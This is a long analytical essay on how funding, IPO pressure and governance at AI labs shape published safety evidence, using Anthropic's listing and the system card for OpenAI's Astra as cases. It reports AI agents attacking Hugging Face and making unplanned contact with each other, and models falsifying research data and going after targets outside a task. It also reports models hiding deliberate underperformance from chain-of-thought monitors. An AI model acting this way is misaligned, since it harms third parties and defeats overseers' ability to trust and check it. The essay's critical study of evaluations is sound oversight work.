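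The usual measures of quality don't explain this. Sponsored studies had better blinding (concealing who is getting which treatment) and were similar in most other respects, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Sponsors seem to influence research in ways that a standard checklist misses. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists possible ways, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how much "spin" they put on them.

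Lisa Bero, the senior author, overstated the case when she called the review "definitive evidence" of bias. Her team rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look likely to work. Only four papers covered how sponsorship affects findings of harm, and their results were compatible with a large effect in either direction. That is a serious gap for anyone applying the review to AI safety, where harm is the main question.

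Sponsorship can have a much larger effect on how people summarise research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated each review's quality without knowing who had written it. Authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 reviews that found passive smoking harmless. After allowing for quality, peer review, topic and date, Barnes and Bero found that a link to the industry multiplied the odds of this conclusion by 88. If an author without such links had a 12.5% chance of finding no harm, an author with them would have about a 93% chance.

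The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is very large. The industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger as well as swaying others, and either way readers got a distorted picture.

A funded opinion can still be correct. UCSF (2019) summarises a study of 826 articles on whether smokers should switch to less harmful products, such as e-cigarettes. Articles with tobacco industry support were far more likely to favour switching, but those without it were about evenly divided. Since many articles without industry support also favoured switching, a reader would have to look at the evidence to find out who was right.

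Credit ratings provide a cleaner test, because two agencies rated the same bonds and changed who paid them at different times. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

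*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the rise differently. After the change, the agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults than those that charged investors, probably because the issuers gave them more private information. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have been more accurate. Charging investors can also create a conflict of interest. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave a company higher ratings when an important client had invested in it, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it.

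### What carries over to AI

Like drug companies, AI labs decide what to test, run most of the tests and choose how to describe the results. But labs have more room for judgement, because there is no agreed test for whether a model will deceive its developer, while medicine has settled methods for comparing two treatments. The National Academies committee thinks improper influence is easier when methods are less standardised. Another difference is that drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new medicine.

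The history of credit ratings suggests that close ties between a rater and the company it rates can make the evidence both better informed and more favourable. Likewise, a lab's assessment of its own model may be the best informed one available, but the lab has an interest in a favourable result, somewhat as a borrower would if it rated its own credit.

These numbers can't be applied to AI labs. Lundh and colleagues could compare thousands of sponsored and independent trials, but there are only a few frontier models and very little independent research on each before release, so nobody can yet say that a lab is 1.3 times as likely as an outsider to call a model safe.

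The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. Tobacco executives could protect themselves by not smoking, whereas lab employees would suffer in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. The industry's reviewers played down the danger of tobacco, while many lab leaders talk openly about the danger of AI, though doing so may benefit their companies commercially.

### The money at stake

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including staff options. The shares ended the day 17% higher, according to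 WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

In October, Anthropic also had commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The figure was $900.9 billion by the time of the listing, with about $70.7 billion due within 12 months of September 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so the first year's payments would take almost nine-tenths of that, before staff costs.

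Anthropic can afford this for now. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. He attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting rule that required Anthropic, as its share price rose, to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. But its total commitments are about 11 times its annual sales at the October rate. It will probably need much higher revenue to meet them, and it will need to keep producing models that customers prefer to its rivals' to get that revenue.

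Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion. That would be strong growth for almost any other company, but Mowshowitz considers it slow for Anthropic. He thinks the practical quality of its models was weak for a time, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants the law to slow down.

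A rough calculation shows why delays are hard to accept. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If all that growth depended on new models, delaying them by six weeks would leave annualized revenue about $14 billion lower than without the delay. The true loss must be smaller, because existing models also win customers, but a tenth of that $14 billion would still be $1.4 billion a year.

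Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its managers can also see every day what investors think of their decisions. After the financial crisis, Moody's employees testified that the company's culture had changed when it went public, and that managers had pushed them to focus on revenue and market share. Anthropic could be different, especially since its founders have kept voting control.

OpenAI's finances are harder to check. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June. It had not published a version when Anthropic listed, and it expects to go public in 2027. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had told investors that its growth accelerated after the launch of Astra. The source also said that OpenAI's annualized sales had reached $50 billion and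 that the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

*OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan) reports that Brockman gave a different explanation in November. He attributed a 70% rise in the third quarter to a doubling of business sales, which he said reflected investments made over time. Astra reached customers only in the last month of that quarter, so it probably explains just part of the rise. Still, when a company tells investors that a new model sped up its growth, it gives them a reason to expect another new model.

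Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its own listing in June. Releasing a model late wouldn't threaten the survival of any of them. They may still feel pressure to hurry, as Google did when ChatGPT seemed to endanger its search business. Outsiders also find it harder to work out how much money depends on one model, because these companies' accounts cover so much else. Google also owns 13.7% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $147 billion at the offer price, so it profits from a competitor's success as well as its own.

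### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a wider public good. OpenAI's operating company has had the same legal form since 2025. Directors of such a company can choose safety over profit without breaking their duty to shareholders, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so the people a model might endanger have no right to sue on that basis.

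Anthropic's seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a Class T share that lets it choose most of the board.

| Who | What they can do | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, by majority vote | Win general shareholder votes and elect the remaining directors | The board on running the company, and the Trust on most board seats |
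| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of the board | The founders and employees acting together |
| The board | Oversee the company and replace its chief executive | The Trust, by removing directors |
| Ordinary shareholders | Cast the other 49.9% of the votes | The founders |
| Amazon, Google and other holders of Class N shares | Nothing by voting | Does not apply |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If Amodei wanted to release a model, the Trust's directors could refuse and even dismiss him. The founders could not remove those directors by themselves, but according to Mowshowitz, they could overrule the Trust with the employees' help. The final decision would then belong to shareholders who would probably profit from the release, although some of them are also the people most worried about AI.

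The founders' special share protects them from impatient investors, but they are large investors themselves. They own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and they sold shares worth almost $2 billion in the listing. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, so the pledge would leave him with about $4 billion. That greatly reduces what he personally stands to gain, but a donor who hopes to cure diseases with the money still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

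The voting power of Anthropic's founders does not depend on how many shares they own, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The founders could therefore give away their stakes early and keep control of the company, which would remove most of the financial conflict.

The Trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both may be good at questioning managers, but they will have to rely on Anthropic's staff for the technical details. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts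 Anthropic from the requirement that the committee nominating its directors be independent. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

A charity called the OpenAI Foundation formally controls OpenAI. Under a restructuring in October 2025, it appoints and can remove the operating company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Investors cannot outvote it. But at the time of the restructuring the two boards had nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling decisions they had made as company directors. The Foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the company. It has to spend the proceeds on good causes, but it has more to spend when OpenAI's value rises.

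OpenAI's earlier structure also gave a nonprofit board the final say, and in November 2023 the board used it to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them thought the directors had failed to explain their decision. They also had shares to sell in a deal that the dismissal had put at risk. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its employees. Anthropic's Trust could face the same problem if it opposed both the founders and the staff.

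Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable trust or foundation. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. Either man could delay or release a dangerous model, and shareholders could do little about it.

### Staff shares and the freedom to criticise

Labs pay their employees partly in shares, which they usually earn over several years. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares held by people who had been there for at least two years, up to $2 million each. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that the offer valued the company at $61.5 billion. Its valuation at the listing was about 24 times as high, though the share price rose less because Anthropic had issued new shares. The listing should make thousands of current and former employees millionaires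 on paper.

Unvested shares give an employee a reason to stay and avoid trouble. Shares she can sell may have the opposite effect, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign and speak out. A stock market listing may weaken the conflict for long-serving staff who sell, while newer colleagues would still have unvested shares to lose. Some people accept that loss, as Coxon did when he left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

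Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and its documents included a threat to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. When Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they conflicted with the company's mission and said Anthropic was removing them.

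OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, which protects employees who report problems to the authorities. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also barred large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to officials or managers. These protections don't cover everything an employee might tell a journalist. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also still apply, so a former employee who is free to call a lab reckless may be unable to publish the test result that convinced him.

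### Why a company might still be careful

Safety can also be good for business. In December 2025, Amodei said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are needed to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Business customers now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30% earlier, and Brockman says that winning them requires building confidence in the technology. By September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 a year, many of whom would presumably leave if Claude started deleting their files.

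But customers mostly care about what a model does to them. The people at risk from a training run may never have bought anything from the lab, so they have no business to take elsewhere. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, yet OpenAI's annual rate of sales rose by 70% that quarter. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins at the end of the same month and grew by 47%. Neither company seems to have lost much business over these incidents. Customers may have reasonably concluded that the products they used had stronger safeguards than the models being tested.

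Money can also make it easier for a lab to be cautious. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as quoted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. He has a point, since a lab with more than $100 billion can survive a delay that might ruin one about to run out of cash. Professional investors also examine a listed company's claims and can sue if it misleads them. In the credit rating experiment, participants were less biased when the company they rated had more sophisticated investors. But such investors have more reason to look for dangers that could hurt the share price than for harm the company would never have to pay for.

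Liability is supposed to make companies pay for such harm. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, which is enough to worry a company's board. But Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue, so the settlement came long after the decisions that led to it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. The risk of lawsuits gives Anthropic a reason to prevent damage that a court could trace to Claude. That risk is smaller when victims never find out whose agent was responsible, and Hugging Face did not know whose agent had harmed it until OpenAI told it.

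## How incentives shape published safety evidence

A lab's safety evidence can be too favourable even if everyone involved is honest. Before a release, people at the lab choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how long to keep trying. They also decide what score counts as dangerous, which results to publish and how to word them. Each decision may be reasonable, but people who want to release the model may lean each time towards the option that makes it look safer.

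Suppose a lab's published evidence would normally reveal an unsafe model 90% of the time, and each of the six decisions cuts that chance by a tenth. The chance falls to about 48% (0.9 × 0.9⁶), although no single decision looks like misconduct.

### Choosing the tests

The same model can look safe or alarming depending on the test. OpenAI's Astra system card reports how often Astra and Sol overstepped their limits in several situations.

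| Situation | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff (serious misbehaviour only) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Tricky office tasks, with the safety instructions customers get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tricky office tasks without those instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Very hard hacking tasks, with a tempting target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks in which the model has just met a barrier | 64% | 19% |

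Sol misbehaved in one in 740 tasks during ordinary work, and in almost two-thirds of tasks built to tempt it. Both figures are useful, but OpenAI could truthfully report either one alone, and readers would get a very different idea of Sol depending on which they saw.

OpenAI published the whole range. It also admitted that during internal testing it noticed agents working for the same user in Codex contacting one another, which none of the measurements in the card covers. This gap is important because agents' unplanned messages helped the July attack on Hugging Face spread.

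A lab can also test a different version of a model from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 with a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena does not measure safety, but a safety result from a version that wasn't released would be just as misleading.

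### Effort and time

A test for dangerous abilities can only find what the testers manage to get out of the model. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 problems that required finding and exploiting flaws in real products. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts let Astra work for much longer, with up to 64 helper agents. Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12 hours. The targets differed, but if OpenAI had stopped at Irregular's tests, it could have honestly described Astra as less dangerous than the longer tests showed.

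Scoring methods also affect published results. One 60-question test covers practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Astra model answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% that the company treats as a warning level. But Astra refused many of them, and OpenAI counted each refusal as correct in case the model could have answered the question. That raised the score to 90%, so OpenAI's choice of method made its model look more dangerous.

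No public evidence shows a frontier lab deliberately testing a model leniently, but a lab may assign too few people or computers to the work. Anthropic said in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It called safety work "resource-intensive" in a draft of its prospectus but did not disclose how much it spent. Six per cent may be enough, but safety researchers have to compete for computers with colleagues who are building the next model.

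Chris Canal, an evaluator, told Axios that the time outside testers get before a launch had fallen from about five weeks to as little as five days. This is one person's account, and he didn't name the companies, so it doesn't establish five days as the industry average.

One of Astra's testers, Apollo Research, had even less time. It had a near-final version for three days, and for only two of those days it had fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. Apollo completed 10,000 runs of a task in which Astra could falsify research data. Astra did so in 17 of them, compared with 36 of 100 runs for Sol. Computers can carry out thousands of runs at once, but people need time to read the results and design new tests when something looks odd. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of its samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness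 and the limited time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

AISI also had limited time and could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI published both organisations' caveats. But OpenAI decided when to launch, and it would have had better evidence if it had given both organisations more time.

### Thresholds, publication and wording

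A developer can avoid the stricter protections in its own safety framework by setting a higher threshold for them. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, to decide whether Astra had reached the "Critical" level in biology. It set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

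When a company replaces its tests and sets the new pass marks itself, people have reason to be suspicious. Here the change did not affect the verdict, because Astra also scored far below the thresholds on the two tests OpenAI was retiring.

Outsiders can't always tell how close a model came to a company's safety threshold. Astra solved 32 of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for "High" ability at self-improvement, but doesn't give the threshold in its discussion of the result, so readers can't tell whether Astra was one fault away from it or nine. Obsolete reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the next safety level.

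Labs also control when people see the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Customers could use both models before they could read the safety results, and labs have taken even longer to disclose some incidents. For Astra, OpenAI left parts of its internal safeguards report out of the public version because they might help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't check whether it applies to everything OpenAI left out.

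Finally, companies choose how to describe their results. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI rewrote its section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored. It removed a chart comparing models, saying it wanted to reduce confusion, and added examples of the reasoning. Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in its June card, which made the summary match the body. People who read only the summary or an early version could draw a different conclusion from the same tests, though neither edit proves bias.

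### What the Astra documents support

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the smartest and best aligned in the world. The system card cannot establish that Astra is the best aligned, because its alignment tests compare Astra only with OpenAI's own models.

The card does contain good evidence that Astra improves on Sol. OpenAI placed both models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted harmful outcomes that the user had not wanted, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. The overall rate fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra.

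Customers' agents, however, normally have a confirmation policy, which specifies when they should stop and ask the user. With that policy in place, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a drop of about 63%.

| Harmful outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
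| Leaked data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The rates without the policy are better evidence about the model, while the rates with the policy are closer to what customers get. Giving Sol the policy produced most of the improvement on unauthorised transactions. OpenAI also trained Astra to be careful with such actions, so the results show that the training worked on this kind of task. They are much weaker evidence about whether Astra would deceive its developer or attack another company.

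AISI came closer to testing that. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in two of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so AISI doesn't know how it would behave in a real one. OpenAI's card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so it doesn't show whether Astra improved on Sol.

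Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's even in tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. When researchers told both models to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor looking for this caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. This is evidence that Astra can hide misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that Astra would do so without being told to. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did far better, missing almost none of the sabotage in one set of coding tasks.

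Weaker monitoring also makes some apparent safety improvements harder to interpret. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought flagged 73 serious cases of misbehaviour for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, the real improvement was smaller. For the two models to have seriously misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra as Sol (34/73 ≈ 47%). That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting stored data, so Astra probably did improve, but we can't be sure how much.

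OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary, lists better alignment third and reduced monitorability fifth. Its only alignment figures are for the coding tasks, where Astra received "roughly half as many flags", although OpenAI could have led with the fall from 18.8% to 3.4%. OpenAI also states plainly, in a separate heading, that monitorability has decreased.

The summary is less fair in other ways. OpenAI describes the monitoring findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", tests in which researchers push the model to evade monitors, although the decline also appeared in ordinary tests. OpenAI also claims that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but doesn't mention AISI's result. The launch page covers the alignment findings but omits the monitoring findings.

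OpenAI justified releasing Astra despite the monitoring problem by pointing to good results on its alignment tests. But it also concedes that if Astra secretly underperformed on tests, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". (Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes this sentence without its last word, which makes the admission sound stronger.) OpenAI was therefore relying on good test results to compensate for a weakness that makes those results less trustworthy. The results are still some evidence, since nobody has shown that Astra cheated on the tests, but they are a poor substitute for being able to check whether it did.

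### What Anthropic tells different audiences

Anthropic describes danger very differently depending on who is reading.

| Audience | Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the June 2026 system card | Alignment risk is "very low" | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Readers of the August risk report | Risk from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings is "low" | Anthropic's current systems |
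| The public and policymakers, September | AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet within six to 12 months | AI in the near future |
| Investors, October | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | AI in general, with no date or probability |

These statements can all be true, because a company can think today's model is fairly safe and a later one might not be. Amodei's warning about the internet, reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, was much more specific than anything comparable in the prospectus. He has also asked lawmakers for powers to block dangerous training, which would make little sense if every risk were very low. But an official who read only the system card and an investor who read only the prospectus might not realise that both documents described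 the same company's technology.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that models' possible awareness of its evaluations is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan quotes another warning, that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at concealing their objectives. That uncertainty also applies to the card's assessment of "very low", so readers of the card need to know about it at least as much as investors do.

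Much of the prospectus's style comes from the law. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over material false statements or misleading omissions in the document that registers its shares for sale. Lawyers therefore list almost everything that could go wrong. They must describe the risk to investors, so Anthropic follows its warnings about autonomous agents with the harm an incident could do to its business. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, as saying that long lists of risks are common.

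Anthropic's list of risks takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 pages in its own. Length is a poor measure of honesty here because SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet, and a long list can bury an important risk among dozens of ordinary ones.

The law also discourages companies from describing AI's risks too vividly. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its own statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti's main complaint is that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. For example, he found no mention that people may lose professional skills by relying too much on AI. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of the risks to the public. This is more reasonable than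 expecting securities lawyers to cover those risks in a prospectus, which was never meant for that purpose.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus downplays the danger "quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary business problem. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. The delay to its next training run, announced a month later, supports this second criticism. It is striking that the prospectus gives no probability for the danger, since Amodei has publicly given one. But that is his personal estimate, and lawyers would probably have advised against including it even if the whole board agreed.

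Anthropic's message about speed also varies. It told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni point out that it released a new Opus model in September, ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that most of the slowdown has to be industry-wide, which would reconcile the two positions. Investors could still reasonably expect frequent releases while policymakers expected restraint.

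### How far a claim should move a reader

A safety claim is stronger evidence if the company would be unlikely to make it about an unsafe system. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe, so a reader starts with a 20% probability that any one of them is unsafe. The company calls 95% of the safe systems safe, but it also calls 60% of the unsafe ones safe, perhaps because its tests missed something or its staff gave the model the benefit of the doubt.

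The lab will call 760 of the safe systems safe, and 120 of the unsafe ones. The probability that a system is unsafe after the lab has called it safe is therefore

120 / (120 + 760) ≈ 14%

The reader has learned only a little. Suppose an independent tester assesses the systems instead, and is just as accurate on safe systems but passes only 10% of the unsafe ones. It passes 20 unsafe systems and 760 safe ones, so the probability that a system it passes is unsafe falls to 20/780, or about 3%.

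How much the lab's claim helps depends mostly on how often it would miss an unsafe system or excuse one.

| Share of unsafe systems that the lab calls safe | Probability that a system is unsafe after the lab calls it safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 19% |

Two people can therefore read the same system card and reasonably disagree about the model because they trust the company to different degrees. Nobody knows which row applies to a real lab, but a company could give readers some idea by publishing how often its tests catch flaws that researchers deliberately planted in models.

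An outside check adds less if the tester shares the lab's mistakes. If the lab and the tester both call a system safe and their errors are independent, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 1.6%. But if the tester relies on the lab's data and repeats half of the lab's mistakes on unsafe systems, the probability is nearly 8%. METR had access to private material when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Such access is valuable partly because it lets a tester find mistakes it would otherwise repeat.

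Under the same assumptions, an admission is much more informative than a reassurance. The lab calls 80 of the unsafe systems and 40 of the safe ones unsafe, so its saying that a system is unsafe raises the probability that it is from 20% to 67%. OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor therefore deserves more weight than its claim that Astra is better aligned, even though both came from the same people.

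### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should be suspicious of a seller who stays silent about quality. Suppose five labs have measured how often their models seriously misbehave, and the rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each lab can prove its rate or say nothing, but it can't lie. Customers know the range of rates and that every lab has run the test.

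1. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 3%. The labs at 1% and 2% publish because they look better than that.
2. The average for the silent labs is now 4%, so the lab at 3% publishes too.
3. The remaining average is 4.5%, so the lab at 4% publishes.
4. Only the worst lab is still silent, and customers correctly conclude that its rate is 5%.

If this always worked, nobody would need to force labs to publish anything. It works fairly well when people know what is missing. People expected Google and xAI to have tested their models, so they quickly noticed when the model cards were late, and both companies published them.

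The argument fails when outsiders don't know what a lab has tested, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose each lab has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and customers can't tell whether it has. Some silent labs have nothing to report, and their average is still 3%. Others are hiding a 4% or 5% rate. The average for all silent labs is

(0.5 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% + 0.1 × 5%) / 0.7 ≈ 3.4%

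Labs at 4% and 5% now look better if they stay silent. Customers can't punish their silence without also punishing labs that never ran the test. A lab that suspects the result would be bad may prefer not to test, since it can then truthfully say it has found no problem.

People reading a system card may not notice when a measurement is missing. If OpenAI hadn't mentioned that agents were contacting one another in Codex, few outsiders would have noticed that a measurement was missing. Selective publication can also mislead readers. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing any one test and a lab runs ten independent versions of the test, the model has a 97% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The lab could publish only that pass without lying. Readers would be much better protected if labs had to list their tests before running them, as drug companies do when they register clinical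 trials.

### Publishing against one's own interest

Developers reply that they publish a lot of information that a company hiding danger would leave out. Anthropic's own research has found its models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in controlled tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters on the day of Astra's release that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. OpenAI also published Apollo's warning that its favourable results proved little.

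Much of what critics know about Astra's weaknesses comes from OpenAI, which is a good reason to doubt that the labs' documents are just advertising. By the reasoning above, such admissions should carry a lot of weight, though less if talk of danger also makes a company's products seem more impressive, which is a separate dispute.

But publishing some bad news doesn't show that a company has published all of it. A company may find it easy to admit a weakness that every rival shares, or one that outside testers were about to report anyway. OpenAI made its admissions about Astra on the day it released the model, when those admissions could no longer delay the launch. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished product, which is stronger evidence that bad safety results can override its commercial interest.

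## Whether warnings of danger also serve the companies

In the example of 1,000 systems, a lab's admission that a system was unsafe raised the probability that it was unsafe from 20% to 67%. The increase was that large because the lab called only 40 of the 800 safe systems unsafe. If talk of danger wins customers, the lab might call 240 of them unsafe. Its warning would then raise the probability only from 20% to 25% (80 / 320).

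Critics suspect that AI companies benefit from warning about danger. Some think the companies exaggerate it to advertise their products. Others think the companies want rules that hold back competitors, or want to draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Any of these accusations could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Advertising, rules and distraction

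Hindustan Times sums up the theory that the warnings are advertising with an imaginary sales pitch, in which a product that could destroy the world must be able to do wonders for a customer's business. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data company PitchBook, thinks the warnings are aimed at investors. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), he says the leading companies are presenting themselves as the safest bet and building a "moat" against smaller rivals. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI also read as "a positioning statement".

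Supporting this accusation would require evidence that companies describe their models as more dangerous than outside tests find them, or that they choose their warnings to increase sales. Showing that the warnings make a model sound powerful isn't enough, because an accurate warning about a model that is dangerously good at hacking would do the same.

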